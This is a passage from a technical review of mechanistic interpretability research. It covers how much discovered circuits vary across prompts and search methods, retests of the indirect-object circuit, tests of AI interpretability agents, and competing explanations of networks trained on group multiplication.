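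The average overlap was 0.56. It was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with reworded prompts. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the rewording test left out one of the three tasks.

One cause is that a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation as large as the average gives a standard error of 10% of the average. But the search then applies a cutoff, and connections close to it will be included for some sets of prompts and excluded for others.

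The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. For the greater-than task in the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring formula, averaging method and replacement activations. The circuits had between 10 and 33 connections. Six of them gave the same answer as the model on about 80% of prompts, yet overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. On the indirect-object task, overlap was as low as 0.07, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap isn't evidence that two good explanations conflict.

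Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in how to find a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cutoff rule, and the median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement covered whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many parts it involves. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. In the most common statement, the behaviour depended mainly on the early layers, and in the second most common, it depended mainly on the late layers.

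Much of this disagreement came from differences in size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The search therefore finds something, but these percentages count differing statements, not differing circuits, and the 27% mixes very different cases:

| Connections in the circuit | Statements that differ, found circuits | Statements that differ, random circuits |
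|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Large random circuits always produce the same statement because they touch nearly every component, so their consistency is meaningless. Circuits with ten connections account for almost 90% of the same-size disagreements, and they chose the right name on only about 51% of prompts, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. Mahale studied one model on one task and has not yet run a planned second model.

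Attribution graphs also depend on the settings used to prune them. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned graphs for short factual prompts at nine settings and found an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B. Parekh chose settings to prune different parts of a graph, pairing a strict cutoff for nodes with a loose one for connections and vice versa. Researchers who use similar settings would probably get more similar graphs.

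Parekh suggests keeping only the connections that remain under every setting. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the nodes of these consensus circuits with activations from another prompt moved the output almost three times as far towards that prompt's answer as patching the same number of random nodes.

### What a changed circuit shows

Two different circuits for the same behaviour can both be right. If a network has redundant routes to an answer, two searches may find different routes. Each circuit would then be sufficient to produce the behaviour, but neither would be the whole mechanism.

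Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such cases in five Pythia models. In their copying task, a model sees a series of random words, some distracting words and then the beginning of the series again, and has to continue the series. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They searched for a circuit three times for each of these five word sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, and two searches within the same band had average overlaps of only 0.39 to 0.80. The difference between bands is therefore weak evidence that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

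The circuits also functioned similarly. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers then started with the connections common to all bands and added those found only for a single band. The added connections helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own.

Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's copying accuracy to below 0.5%. If the network had a completely separate second route for copying, it would have kept working. The circuits must therefore share something essential and differ mainly in connections that can replace one another.

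To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in all six transformers that used different components for the two rules, but they could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than one to three percentage points. The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the rare-word circuits transfer better because they are larger.

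Mahale applied their measure of agreement to the GPT-2 circuits and got a different result. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. For the tiny circuits that were right about half the time, the low kappa shows only that they don't work. The larger ones were right on up to 95% of prompts, so a low kappa means mainly that their few errors fall on different prompts.

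The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. A researcher with two different circuits can tell which case applies by testing each circuit on the other's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

A stable result can also be wrong, because a method with a consistent bias will find the same wrong circuit every time. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, each method missed at least half of the planted connections overall, yet made the same number of mistakes in all three trials on 11 of the 16 networks.

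The same limit applies to formal guarantees of stability. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that nearly every run includes. Suppose each run drops each example with a probability of 90%, and a part appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone changes five examples, this can affect only the runs that keep at least one of the five, which is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even if the part disappeared from all of those runs, it would still appear in more than half. The general formula for the number of changes a part can survive is

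r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p ⌋

where τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of dropping an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. Anani and colleagues report that their certified circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than the uncertified ones, with the same or better accuracy. The guarantee covers what the search would return, so it doesn't show that the search is looking for the right thing.

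### Published claims, tested again

The indirect-object circuit has been retested more than most. *InterpBench* replaced each component's output in GPT-2 small with its output on another prompt, for 10,000 prompts. Replacing a component in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, but some components outside the circuit changed the answer more often than some inside. Some of this is expected, because the circuit includes backup heads, which matter mainly when other heads fail. Replacing the output of the first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues chose not to study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

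Claims about what a part does are harder to check, because the labels are often imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports on attention head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which an earlier paper had called a previous-token head in that model's indirect-object circuit. An AI agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so the researchers examined the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

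The 42% is far above chance, so the label describes a real tendency, but it is a poor description of what the head does in general. The earlier claim, though, concerned the head's role in one task, and the head could play that role reliably while behaving differently on other text. As in the earlier French example, the label may be true only on the data examined. The researchers also found several heads in a Llama model that had been described in published work as fetching the value stored in a box but did not consistently do so.

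The researchers gave the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. It chose its own experiments, running about 14 per component. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed set of results and had it write its descriptions in one pass. GPT-5 then judged which published description each answer matched. Both versions often agreed with the published accounts, but the agent did no better overall than the one-pass version.

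This agreement is weak evidence that either system can analyse a circuit. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, yet it never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. For another circuit it didn't recall, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. To see how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Agreement with the published roles barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. So the system was using the data, but it may also have been relying on memory.

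A test that scores agreement with published work assumes that work is correct, which was doubtful for head 2.6. The researchers propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used this to score how well groups bring similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For five published circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groups are therefore better than random ones, but most of the heads are not clearly closer to their own group than to the others.

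### Rival accounts of one network

Sometimes two teams study the same kind of network and publish different mechanisms. This happened with networks that learn the operation of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. One such group is the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

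Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks use matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) ) = trace( ρ(abc⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when abc⁻¹ does nothing, which means that c = ab. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, the matrix for k hours could be a rotation by 30k degrees. The score is then 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 2, and the answer 3 scores about 1.7.

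*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different algorithm for combining shuffles of five and six objects. We can sort the 120 shuffles of five objects into five piles of 24, called cosets, according to where they send the first object. To find where ab (b followed by a) sends the first object, the network needs only where b sends it and where a sends whatever is in that position. Repeating this for the other objects gives the whole answer without multiplying general matrices.

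The same weights can seem to support both the matrix-multiplication account and the coset account. The simplest matrix for a shuffle is a grid of zeros and ones that records where each object goes, so each entry also shows whether the shuffle is in a particular coset. Finding that a network's weights line up with a representation therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a more complete account in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) and judged it with compact proofs. Here, a compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles in the five-object task. It calculates what the network would do if it followed the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real weights could push the output away from that. If the explanation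 fits badly, the bound is too loose for the guarantee to be useful. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

They used their account to write a proof that ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their account captures more of the computation, but it doesn't show that the earlier accounts were false, because an explanation can be correct but too incomplete to support a proof. The 45% doesn't imply an error rate of 55% either, because the other networks may work differently or may follow the account too loosely for the proof to succeed.

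This way of settling a dispute works only if the task has few enough inputs to be defined completely. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, and a proof would have to account for everything in the network that affects the answer.

### Why published circuits have no overall error rate

We have to know what a circuit claim rules out before we can count it as wrong. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching: that the parts found account for every route to the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour. Of the ten papers they audited, none had a section setting out such assumptions, six discussed some of them, and four didn't discuss any explicitly. None reported a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three checked how sensitive their results were.

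Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the coding doesn't cover what the papers say elsewhere. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

When a paper doesn't state its assumptions, it can be hard to tell whether a later result contradicts it. Finding a second route to the same answer refutes a claim that the original circuit was the only route, but not a claim that it was sufficient. Similarly, whether "previous-token head" is the wrong label for head 2.6 depends on whether the label describes the head's behaviour on one task or on all text.

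The circuits that researchers have retested are also a poor sample. Researchers keep retesting the same few, mostly in GPT-2 small, because they can compare their results with earlier ones. Published circuits are not a representative sample either, since people rarely publish failed searches, and Lindsey and colleagues got useful attribution graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts.

The correct connections in the planted circuits are known, but the error rates of 24 to 44% apply to three search methods on 16 tiny networks, most with only two or three connections to find. These rates measure errors in identifying which connections belong to a circuit, not in explaining what its parts do. To estimate an error rate for published circuits, researchers would need to draw a random sample of claims, each stated precisely enough to be shown wrong, and run new experiments on every one, which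 no one has done.
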